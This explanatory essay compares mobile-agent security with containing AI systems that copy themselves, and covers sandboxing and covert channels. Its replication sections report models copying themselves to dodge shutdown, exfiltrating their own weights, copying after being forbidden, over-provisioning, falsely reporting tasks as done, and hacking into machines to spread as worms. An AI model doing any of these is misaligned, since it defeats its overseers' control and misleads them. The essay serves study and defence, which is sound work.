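# Mobile agent security and the containment of self-copying AI systems

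## Programs that travel with their state, and AI systems that copy themselves

A mobile agent is a program that moves from one computer to another partway through its run and continues there, taking along its code, the data it has gathered and a record of the point it had reached. Computer scientists built dozens of systems for such programs in the 1990s, mostly for online shopping, network maintenance and database searches. They soon met a security problem, since an agent could harm the computer that ran it or be harmed by it.

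Artificial intelligence has revived both worries. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers as well as write text. In experiments, AI agents have copied themselves to other machines. The other worry is theft, since a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run it. The older research studied how owners can protect a machine from a program that comes from elsewhere, and a program from a machine that strangers control. How much of that research applies to AI depends on how closely a copied AI system resembles a mobile agent, and the two are less alike than the shared word "agent" suggests.

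### Moving a program while it runs

Two computers normally cooperate by remote procedure call, in which one sends a request and the other runs a procedure it already holds and sends back the result. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) compares this with sending the procedure itself. Suppose a user wants to delete every file older than two months from a file server. By remote procedure call, the user's computer fetches the list of names and ages, then sends a delete request for each old file and gets an acknowledgement for each. Deleting n files this way takes 2(n + 1) messages. A mobile agent that carries the two-month rule can do the whole job on the server, and sending it there takes one message regardless of n.

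As White noted, downloading a program and then running it was already routine. Moving a program that had started was new, and it requires moving more than code. McDonald and Yasinsac, in *Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, list three parts: the program code, which stays the same; the data state, which changes from stop to stop; and the current execution thread, meaning the place the program has reached and the steps it has started but not finished. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup's *Security for Mobile Agents* gives a machine-level list of what travels besides the code, including the program counter (which marks the next instruction), the processor's registers, the stack of unfinished procedure calls and the stored values of variables.

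*Design Issues in Mobile Agent Programming Systems* (Karnik and Tripathi, 1997) describes how a mobile agent moves from one host to another. A host is a machine that runs a visiting program, together with whoever controls that machine. The program calls a migration command and names a destination. Software on its current host, which the paper calls an agent server, stops the program, captures its state, and sends the state and code across the network. The agent server at the destination checks the arrival, restores the state and resumes the program. A mobile agent could not run on a machine without an agent server.

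Systems differed in how much of a program's state they captured. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) defines strong migration as moving the execution state along with the code, so that the program continues exactly where it stopped. Under weak migration, the code travels, perhaps with some data, but the program restarts on arrival.

Farmer and colleagues describe a mobile agent that shops for a flight. It starts on the customer's computer with the customer's requirements, such as two seats on a certain day. It moves to a United Airlines server, searches the flight database there, and stores the flights and fares in its own data. Carrying that data, it moves to an American Airlines server, runs the same search, and compares the results. It then goes to whichever airline has the better offer, reserves the seats, and returns to the customer.

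With strong migration, a programmer can write that trip as one continuous script, and the line after "go to American" runs at American. With weak migration, the program starts again from a fixed entry point at every stop, so the programmer has to store a marker in the data ("United done, fares saved") and write extra code that reads the marker and picks the right step. Strong migration is easier for programmers, but it needs an interpreter that can freeze and restore a running program. Standard Java, the language of most of the later systems, could not do this.

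### The systems, and what people wanted from them

Telescript came first, in 1994, from General Magic, where White worked. It had strong migration from the start and its own language, in which a single instruction, "go", moved a running program to another machine. White pictured a public electronic marketplace. In his example, a customer who has settled on a model of camera sends out a mobile agent from a handheld device. The agent looks up the camera shops in the area, visits each shop's computer in turn, records the three lowest prices, and returns. The customer avoids 25 phone calls and saves $70.

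White's ambitions for mobile agents went beyond shopping. A company that ran an online service decided which programs its servers would offer, so an outside developer with a new idea had to persuade that company first. White hoped that servers open to mobile agents would make the public network more like the personal computer, for which anyone could write software.

IBM's Aglets, released in 1996, was probably the most popular of the Java systems. It had weak migration, so when a program reached a new host, the system called a procedure named "onArrival", and the programmer had to arrange everything from there. The University of Minnesota built Ajanta, another Java system. Dartmouth College built D'Agents, originally called Agent Tcl, which kept strong migration.

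The Dartmouth group was mainly concerned with bad connections. Laptops in the mid-1990s spent much of their time off the network and the rest on slow, unreliable links. *Mobile agents for mobile computing* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1996) describes a mobile agent that leaves a laptop, works elsewhere while the laptop is switched off, and waits on a permanently connected "dock" machine until the laptop reconnects. *D’Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2001) reports a 1999 trial in which sixteen students played soldiers who surrounded and seized a building on the Dartmouth campus. Mobile agents searched databases for them and brought the code for a photo line-up of suspects to their portable computers, so nobody had to install it beforehand.

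By 2000, a University of Stuttgart list held 72 mobile agent systems. Carzaniga and colleagues calculate that about one new system had appeared each month since 1994, and say that very few advanced the state of the art. Mobile agents also saved network traffic in fewer cases than the file-server example suggests. An agent that collects data grows at every stop, so it can generate more traffic than plain requests would. By 2007, Carzaniga and colleagues saw virtually no real-world use of mobile agents, and they gave security as a main reason.

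### Who could attack whom

The standard classification of those security problems comes from *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts the threats into four categories by who attacks whom. NIST withdrew the document in 2018, saying that technology had become far more complex, but the classification is still useful.

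A mobile agent can attack its host. It may pose as a program with more rights than it has, read data that its sender has no permission to see, or use so much processor time and memory that the host can no longer serve anyone. A programming error can cause the same overload unintentionally.

A host has nearly all the advantages when it attacks a mobile agent. It can watch every instruction, read any unencrypted data the program carries, change that data, delay the program, or end it without notice. In the flight example, American's server could raise United's fares in the stored data before the comparison. United, which the agent visits before American, could do more harm by changing the request from two seats to 100. The agent would then fill American's cheap flight with bookings, and real customers would have to fly United. Farmer and colleagues conclude that in many of the most natural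 uses of mobile agents, the parties have no reason to trust one another.

Mobile agents on the same host can attack each other. One might pose as a well-known shop to collect credit card numbers. Another might flood an agent with messages, which costs the victim's owner money if the host charges for processor time. An agent might also complete a deal and later deny that it took place.

The remaining attacks come from outsiders elsewhere on the network. They may attack the host's operating system by conventional means, or intercept a mobile agent in transit and copy it. In an example from Jansen and Karygiannis, an attacker who captures a "buy order" can replay it several times, so that the owner buys more than intended.

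### What a working copy of an AI system needs

The core of a language model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Running the model requires inference software, which loads the weights and computes the model's answers. An AI agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A copy without the original's saved instructions and notes would work but would not continue the original's task. The hardware must have enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to use them, which for a strong model means specialised AI chips. Good inference software and plenty of harnesses are free to download. The scarce parts are the hardware and the weights of the best models, which their developers mostly keep secret.

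In the terms of the 1990s, copying an AI system is closer to weak migration than to strong migration, because nobody has to freeze a half-finished computation. A language model computes its next output from its weights and the text it receives, so starting a copy with the saved text puts it roughly where the original was. Unlike moving, copying leaves the original running, but several mobile agent systems also allowed this through a clone command. Farmer and colleagues warned that nothing could reliably tell a clone from its original, because a mobile agent cannot safely carry a secret key to prove which one it is.

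Weight exfiltration means moving a model's weights out of its developer's control, whether a person does it or the model itself. Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Either can happen without the other. If a spy steals the weights on a disk, they have been exfiltrated, but no AI system has replicated itself, even if the thief later runs the model privately. An AI agent built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) can replicate without any theft, since the developer gave up control of the weights by releasing them. In an intermediate case, only the harness spreads, and each copy keeps sending its requests to the model on the developer's servers. Those copies would act much like the original until the developer closed the account.

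Even a perfect defence against spies stealing secret weights would not stop open-weight models from copying themselves, and vice versa.

### How far the comparison holds

Mobile agents were far smaller than large AI models. Silva, Soares and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the performance of mobile agent systems*, timed eight Java systems on PCs with 300 MHz processors and 128 megabytes of memory. Their test program carried about 1 kilobyte of state and 3.66 kilobytes of code, and two of the eight systems crashed when it was loaded with an extra megabyte of data. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is some 30 million times the size of the test program, and more than the combined memory of a thousand of those PCs. Sending the model over the laboratory's 10-megabit-per-second network would have taken about 31 hours at full speed.

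The roles of attacker and victim also differ between theft and replication. Stolen weights are like the flight-shopping program at a dishonest airline, because a valuable program sits on a machine whose owner is the adversary. The developer would like the program to stay unreadable or fail to run. An AI system that replicates is like the malicious visitor. Defenders want it to be easy to read and stop, so a technique that shields programs from their hosts would help the AI system rather than the defenders.

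| | Mobile agent | Stolen weights | AI system that replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Kilobytes | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes, plus a harness and notes |
| Hardware | An ordinary PC of the 1990s | AI chips with a lot of memory, for a strong model | The same, on every machine that runs a full copy |
| Did the host agree to take part? | Yes, by installing an agent server | Yes, because the thief provides it | Not knowingly |
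| Attacker | A malicious visitor, a malicious host or an outsider | Whoever takes the weights: an outsider, an employee or the model itself | The AI system, or a person who set it going |
| Who wants the program protected? | The person who sent it | The developer | Only someone who gains from its spread |

The row on consent matters most for the old defences, because mobile agents visited hosts that had installed software to receive them. In Ajanta, a host took part by running an agent server, which confined each visiting agent and let the owner of a resource decide which agents could use it. Telescript's "go" instruction could not take a program to an airline's computer unless the airline had installed Telescript. A runaway AI system could use any sufficiently powerful machine on which it managed to start ordinary software, whether somebody had rented that machine out in good faith or the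 AI system had broken in, as the early network worms did. The 1990s designers put their checks on identity, permissions and resource use into the agent server, so a machine without one performs none of these checks unless its operating system or cloud provider supplies an equivalent.

Hardware requirements, however, make the largest AI models easier to contain than mobile agents. Almost any PC in 1999 could host a mobile agent, but a copy of a frontier model needs equipment that relatively few organisations own. Many of those organisations are cloud companies that bill their customers and can see what those customers rent. Hardware requirements help much less against small open-weight models, some of which run on a good laptop.

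## How far AI systems can copy themselves

To spread without human help, an AI system has to get through four stages. First it has to get computers to run on, or the money to rent them, and then a copy of its own weights. Next it has to install those weights on a new machine, along with the software that runs them, and start a working copy. Finally, it has to stay on that machine while people try to shut it down. These stages come from *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025.

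Models differ most at the second stage, which is easy for open-weight models. A model with secret weights has to get them past its developer's security or replicate without them, conceivably by training a successor on text it writes. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested this and other modes of reproduction, and found that small language models can in principle replicate and even evolve. For a large model, training a successor this way is not yet technically or economically feasible.

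### One stage at a time

RepliBench has 65 tasks in 20 families, each testing one skill that replication would require. The institute tested seven leading models of the time on them in a sandbox, with simulated outside services such as cloud providers. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, it had such a chance in 9 families.

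The models were good at renting computers. They failed completely at the identity check that financial companies require of new customers, and they struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights or set up copies that would stay running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes reported tasks as finished without having done anything, or refused to go on after noticing that the environment was simulated.

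A model that fails a test of any skill needed for replication probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes a separate test of each skill may still fail to carry out the tasks in sequence. In 2025 a developer could cite failures on such tests to argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough. That argument has become hard to make now that later experiments have run much more of the sequence from start to finish.

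### Copying to a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai put 32 language models into the same simple harness and told each to set up a running copy of itself on a second machine (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They tested mainly open-weight models, since a copy of a system like ChatGPT would still depend on the developer's server. A copy counted only if its model and harness both ran on the new machine, it answered a greeting, and it could keep running without the original.

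Each system had ten attempts, with a limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the model's size. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Two, built on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range PC, succeeded three times. Success rates correlated with the models' scores on a standard benchmark of general ability, with a coefficient of about 0.69.

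The researchers made it very easy to reach the second machine. They gave the AI system the login details, and both "machines" were containers, meaning isolated compartments, on one physical server. Installation took more work because the researchers had left out some of the required software, and the system had to notice what was missing. In a harder variant, the target's disk was too full, and the AI system deleted files there to make room. By early 2025, fairly ordinary open-weight models could therefore copy and install themselves on a machine they had been given access to, but the experiment did not test whether they could gain that access themselves.

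### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an AI agent can break into another machine as well as copy a model to it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), the agent starts on one machine and has to get into a second through a security flaw, copy a model and harness across, and start the copy. A run succeeds if the copied model answers requests. The group ran more than 1,000 such experiments.

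Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of runs. It needs a single data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Renting one costs one or two dollars an hour. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves in this set-up because their weights stay on their developers' servers. Their task was instead to install a larger Qwen model, whose weights the researchers had left on the first machine. The success rate of Anthropic's models at this task rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

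That jump came almost entirely from Opus 4.6 more reliably moving a very large model and getting it to run on an unfamiliar machine, rather than from better hacking. The break-in was designed to be easy, and Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. But it transferred the complete weights in only eight and ended with a working model in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and ended with a working model in 29.

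All of these percentages leave out the runs in which the model refused the task, and for some models that makes a large difference.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
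| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, but it overstates how often a model would copy itself when asked. Refusals are still a poor safeguard, because Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against one target and never against another, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

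The group also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed itself, the new copy did the same in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same in India. Each target had a different security flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human involvement, after which the researchers stopped the experiment.

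This was a single successful chain. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate per hop was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those rates were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops without a failure. An agent outside these tests could keep trying, so the figure is a better measure of how unreliable a single attempt is than of how far a system that kept trying would get.

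The targets were deliberately weak. Each ran a web application the researchers built with one simple flaw, and none had a firewall for web traffic, intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. The application also contained login details for the whole machine, which real applications seldom do. The researchers named the target in the instruction and gave it a suitable GPU and enough free disk space for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few machines on the internet have that hardware. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding one that is also reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test.

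Outside experts emphasized these limits. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a far less alarming outcome in a company with even moderate monitoring. The comparison is fair to the experiment, but real systems are sometimes poorly defended too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had reached real outside systems during safety tests.

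The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* emphasise model size more. They say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious, and that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to replicate. They worry more about human attackers who use AI. The hardware point seems right for the largest models, but it is weaker for a model with 27 billion weights, and weaker still in data centres that do AI work, where people move large models all the time.

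The rates above also don't cover models stronger than Opus 4.6 that have been released since, including Mythos 5. On targets this easy, the best current models would probably exceed 81%. How they would do against well-defended machines is much less clear.

### A worm in a simulated company

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks relied on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to generate a separate attack for each machine it targets. The model fits on a single GPU.

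In each of 15 trials, the worm ran unattended for a week in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them (61.8% of the network). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Some machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using published information about those flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

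The 61.8% includes copies with and without a model. On captured machines with a suitable GPU, the worm installed the weights and could run by itself. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent its requests to a captured GPU machine. Defenders who disconnected the GPU machines would therefore have cut off many of the other copies from the model, though each captured GPU machine gave the worm another place to run independently.

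Only 44% of the small model's individual break-in attempts worked, but it made up for this by having many copies try the same machine. It also kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the installation. With those tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a running copy. In the Palisade experiments, the models had to handle the installation themselves, and most of the weaker ones failed.

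Every machine in the simulated company had at least one flaw that the worm could use. None ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could contact every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than a traditional worm would, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding. According to their published answers to questions, they have withheld the model's name and the harness's design. Withholding these details is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check how much of the result comes from the model rather than the people who built the harness.

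### Small models on cheap devices

The experiments so far all needed at least one proper GPU. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that this requirement may soon disappear. They expect that within months small models will be able to spread across cheap connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens.

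Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model can run on such hardware. A model with 9 billion weights set up a working model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also bought 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a model with 26 billion weights across them because no single box had enough memory. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), so a paragraph of 300 tokens would take about 13 minutes. If an attack on one new device took 300 such paragraphs, the 15 boxes would need nearly three days to write them. Zhou and Freeman expect such systems to take days to double in number.

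*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which an AI worm was placed on one of eight networked cloud machines that behaved like Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

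Nolan reports that small models did better when they could leave notes for later copies. The first generation managed the set-up task 45% of the time, while later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time. The weights stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from text that the copies carried with them, much as a mobile agent carries its data state.

Critics responded within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that it still failed to support the headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist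 Brandon Vigliarolo.

Kurtzer is right about the missing login, and the Anthropic researchers concede this by calling their result an upper bound on success in the real world. His complaint about the orders to spread matters less, because anyone who built a worm would give it the same orders. A more serious weakness is that GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. A different model ended up on the devices, and switching off that one server would have stopped all the copying.

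If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate. A model that fits on cheap hardware could then do the copying, although a model with 26 billion weights still needed 15 boxes. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Saxton's home experiment gives some idea of how a much smaller model behaves. A model with 1 billion weights, running on a cheap computer, had a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

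### Being able to copy and trying to copy

In all of the main trials above, people told the AI system to copy itself. The results therefore measure whether a system can replicate if it tries (its capability). Testing whether it would try without being told to (its propensity) requires different experiments.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a routine job in which copying was useful but nobody had asked for it. In the main test, an AI agent managed an online service running on a cluster of machines and had to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. The agent could start more copies of its own service when the load rose. The researchers counted the copies it started and measured the overuse rate, which is the share of trials in which it started more than the job required.

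Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed the job in all ten trials. Claude started two copies per trial and never exceeded what the job required, while Qwen started 66 copies in total and exceeded the requirement every time. They would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether a model could copy itself. Over half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. Models that reasoned before acting were less prone to this. Qwen3-8B, for example, made too many copies in 50% of trials with reasoning switched on and in 70% with it off.

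In a variant with conflicting instructions, the researchers forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying in 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32B still copied in 90% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 copied in all of them, although it had earlier shown perfect restraint in the number of copies it made. A threat of shutdown did not make any of these four models copy more often than in the standard test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report of February 2026, describes a harsher scenario in which an automated process keeps removing the agent's services to reclaim resources.

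Calling this behaviour escape would overstate what happened. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, and adding copies of a service is the normal response to heavy demand. Claude's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so its "copies" were copies of the service it was managing. An agent that starts six copies when two would be enough resembles a careless administrator. Even without any wish to survive, it can cause trouble by using up machines that other people need.

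Evidence of AI systems copying themselves to survive comes from more contrived situations. Pan and colleagues gave one AI system a file announcing that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and told it to keep the system running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. Nobody had explicitly told it to do this, but copying itself was a way to follow the instruction. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, took the chance to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

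The AI Security Institute, however, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as its measure of the capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Together, the results suggest that models copy themselves when an order or an unusual situation makes copying look useful, and rarely otherwise. This is only moderately reassuring, because the worm experiments needed a person with bad intentions and a capable model, and such a person could use a model that has no inclination of its own to spread.

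### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

Governments and AI companies once treated replication as a clear warning sign. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul named it among the abilities that could let an AI system evade human oversight. Large developers publish safety frameworks that define which abilities require added safeguards before a model is released, and early versions featured replication prominently. OpenAI listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks.

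OpenAI and Anthropic have both given autonomous replication a lower priority in their safety frameworks, according to Air and colleagues, who reviewed the frameworks in May 2026. Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of security and misuse protection. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved it from the tracked risks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

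The companies relaxed these rules just as the measured ability was climbing, which looks odd. There is a case for the change, because capability alone is a crude trigger now that a free model with 27 billion weights can replicate on easy targets. Holding back a closed model would do nothing about the free one. But such frameworks can cover little, since they bind only the companies that write them, and the models that copied their own weights in these experiments were open-weight models from other developers.

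## Sandboxing and the limits of isolation

The owner of a computer can restrict any program that runs on it, regardless of who built the program or what the developer's safety framework covers. The usual method is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Designers of mobile agent systems used sandboxes to protect hosts. AI companies now use them to test AI agents that are good at breaking into computers.

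Jansen and Karygiannis describe the ideal as a reference monitor, an old term for software that controls every access a program makes. The program must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and the monitor must be small enough to analyse and test. It is hard to meet all these conditions and still let the program do useful work.

### Keeping a program in its own memory

Untrusted code can do damage by overwriting another program's memory or by jumping into another program's code. Operating systems normally prevent both by giving each program its own address space, a private range of memory that the processor enforces. This barrier is strong but slow to cross. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) timed a one-byte exchange between two address spaces on a workstation at about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary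 procedure call. At that speed, a host that called a visiting program five thousand times a second would spend all its time on these exchanges.

Their alternative puts the untrusted program in the same address space as the host's software and rewrites the program so that it cannot leave its part of memory. The program gets one region for its code and another for its data, and all addresses within a region begin with the same bits. A modified compiler inserts a few extra instructions before each unsafe instruction, meaning a write or jump whose target cannot be verified before the program runs.

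The inserted instructions can check the first bits of the target address and stop the program if those bits are wrong. This takes four instructions and shows the programmer exactly where the fault lies. Alternatively, they can mask the address by overwriting its first bits with the correct ones, which takes only two instructions. Suppose, in a simplified version with six-digit addresses, that the program's data region contains every address starting with 42. If the program tries to write to 971305, the mask replaces the first two digits and the write goes to 421305, where it may damage the program's own data but cannot affect anyone else's.

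A hostile program might jump past the inserted instructions, straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserved a few of the processor's registers (its small set of working slots) for the inserted code. Every unsafe write takes its address from a reserved register, which always holds an address inside the region, so a program that skips the mask still can't write outside it. Before the program starts, a separate verifier inspects the code and rejects it if any unsafe instruction lacks this protection, so the host doesn't have to trust whoever compiled it.

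Masking writes and jumps slowed a set of test programs by about 4% on average, and a call into the confined program took about 1.1 microseconds. Masking was enough for a host that only needed protection from damage, but it let the program read everything in the shared address space. A host with secrets also had to confine reads, which raised the slowdown to 22% on one type of machine and 18% on another.

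Fault isolation has lasted better than the mobile agents it could have protected. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues (2022) list WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web browsers, among its descendants. Yedidia writes in *Lightweight Fault Isolation* that demand has been growing because cloud companies need to run many customers' untrusted code with little delay. But a program that fault isolation confines to its own memory can still delete files or send data over the network if the host carries out its requests, so somebody has to decide which requests to allow.

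### Interpreters without the dangerous commands

Many mobile agent systems used interpreted languages. An interpreter reads a program one command at a time and carries out each command itself, so the program never controls the processor directly. If the interpreter has no command for deleting files, the program cannot delete files.

Safe Tcl, a restricted form of the scripting language Tcl, isolated visiting programs in what its designers called a padded cell. A visiting program ran in a "safe" interpreter, which screened out harmful commands before they could reach the main interpreter. A host could also run several safe interpreters with different policies, such as a strict one for programs from strangers and a looser one for programs from known senders. The Dartmouth group used Safe Tcl in the early development of D'Agents.

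Interpreted programs run more slowly than compiled ones, but sandboxing's greater drawback was that it made programs less useful. In *On Mobile Code Security*, Hefeeda and Bhargava (2001) describe sandboxes of increasing size. The smallest gives a program the processor, the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and its own memory. A larger one adds the server the program came from, and the next adds particular files and machines. The largest has no restrictions. The flight-shopping agent would be useless in the smallest, since it needs the airline's database and a way to move on to other machines. Loureiro, Molva and Roudier, in *Mobile Code Security*, call programs in a strict sandbox "seldom useful".

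Jansen and Karygiannis write that a safe interpreter should refuse, for example, a command that runs arbitrary data as a program. AI agents depend on that ability because they write and run commands and scripts as they work. Without it, an agent would be little more than a chatbot. Anyone who puts an AI agent in a sandbox must therefore grant a permission that designers in the 1990s wanted to withhold, and rely on the sandbox to isolate whatever the agent runs.

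### The rise and end of Java's sandbox

Java had the most ambitious sandbox of the period, and most later mobile agent systems inherited it. In the first version, code already on the machine could do anything, while an applet (a small program that a web browser downloaded) could not touch files or open network connections freely. A component called the security manager decided what to allow. Mullan (2021) recalls in *JEP 411*, a formal proposal to change Java, that this was manageable because the first version had only eight core packages of library code.

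Signed applets soon made the distinction between local and remote code less clear, and Java 1.2 replaced it with detailed permissions. All code started out untrusted, and the user could give a program the right to, say, read one directory. The security manager enforced these permissions through stack inspection. It checked the stack, the record of which procedure called which, and allowed an operation only if all the code in that chain had permission for it.

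Suppose a visiting program is not allowed to write files, but it calls a library on the host that is. When the library tries to write a file, the security manager first checks the permissions of every caller in the chain, a process called stack inspection. The write fails because the visitor lacks permission, even though the library has it. Without stack inspection, the visitor could have used the trusted library to write the file.

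The rule also blocked harmless operations. When a program asks for the local time, the library reads a time-zone file that the program itself may have no right to read. The library's programmers therefore needed a way to mark such actions so that the inspection checked only the library's permissions. Each exception was safe only if its programmer had considered what a hostile caller might do with it.

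As Java grew, such things could go wrong in more places. By the time its Security Manager was disabled, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to assert their own privileges, according to Mullan and Buckley in *JEP 486*. A monitor spread over that many places is too large for anyone to analyse in full.

Developers avoided Java's security manager partly because its permissions were hard to configure. As Mullan explains, someone who wanted to restrict only file reading had to list every other permission the program needed, because the system had no way to allow everything except one action. An application also needed all the permissions of the libraries it called, unless those libraries were written to rely on their own permissions. The checks were often unacceptably slow, so Java left the security manager off by default for programs started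 from the command line. Most of the few applications that did switch it on granted their code every permission. Even when used properly, the security manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list.

Java 17 marked the security manager for removal in 2021, and nobody has been able to enable it since Java 24, released in March 2025. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a later release will remove the rest of its programming interface. Mullan and Buckley add that several early Java features rested on "a vision of mobile objects" that never caught on. They advise developers to confine a Java program from outside, with the tools used for any other program.

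In 2001, Hefeeda and Bhargava considered the problem of protecting hosts from visiting code "almost solved". The methods they had in mind were sound enough in principle, but Java's history suggests that a sandbox also has to be simple enough for ordinary developers to configure, and Java's sandbox was too complicated for them.

### The confinement problem

A sandbox can enforce every rule about files and networks and still leak data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

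Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as a file that the program writes and the program's owner later reads. Lampson called files and similar shared records storage channels. Legitimate channels are meant to carry some information to the owner, but can carry more than the customer intended. His example was the bill for using the program, which may depend on the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For instance, a program affects how busy the computer is, and another program on the same computer can detect this.

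Total isolation would close all of these channels, but an isolated program could not call any other program, not even the operating system. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" and proposed a weaker one, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. A trustworthy program here is one that will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it.

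Covert channels remained the hardest to close. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that an operating system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels makes the system unreasonably slow. Lampson had already suggested a compromise: accept some leakage and limit its rate.

How well that compromise works depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, a 40-character password leaks in about a third of a second, while 140 gigabytes of model weights would take about 35 years. Covert channels this slow are therefore a poor way to steal a large model, and caps on outgoing data also rely on the weights' size. However, such channels can easily pass a password or a short message to another AI agent.

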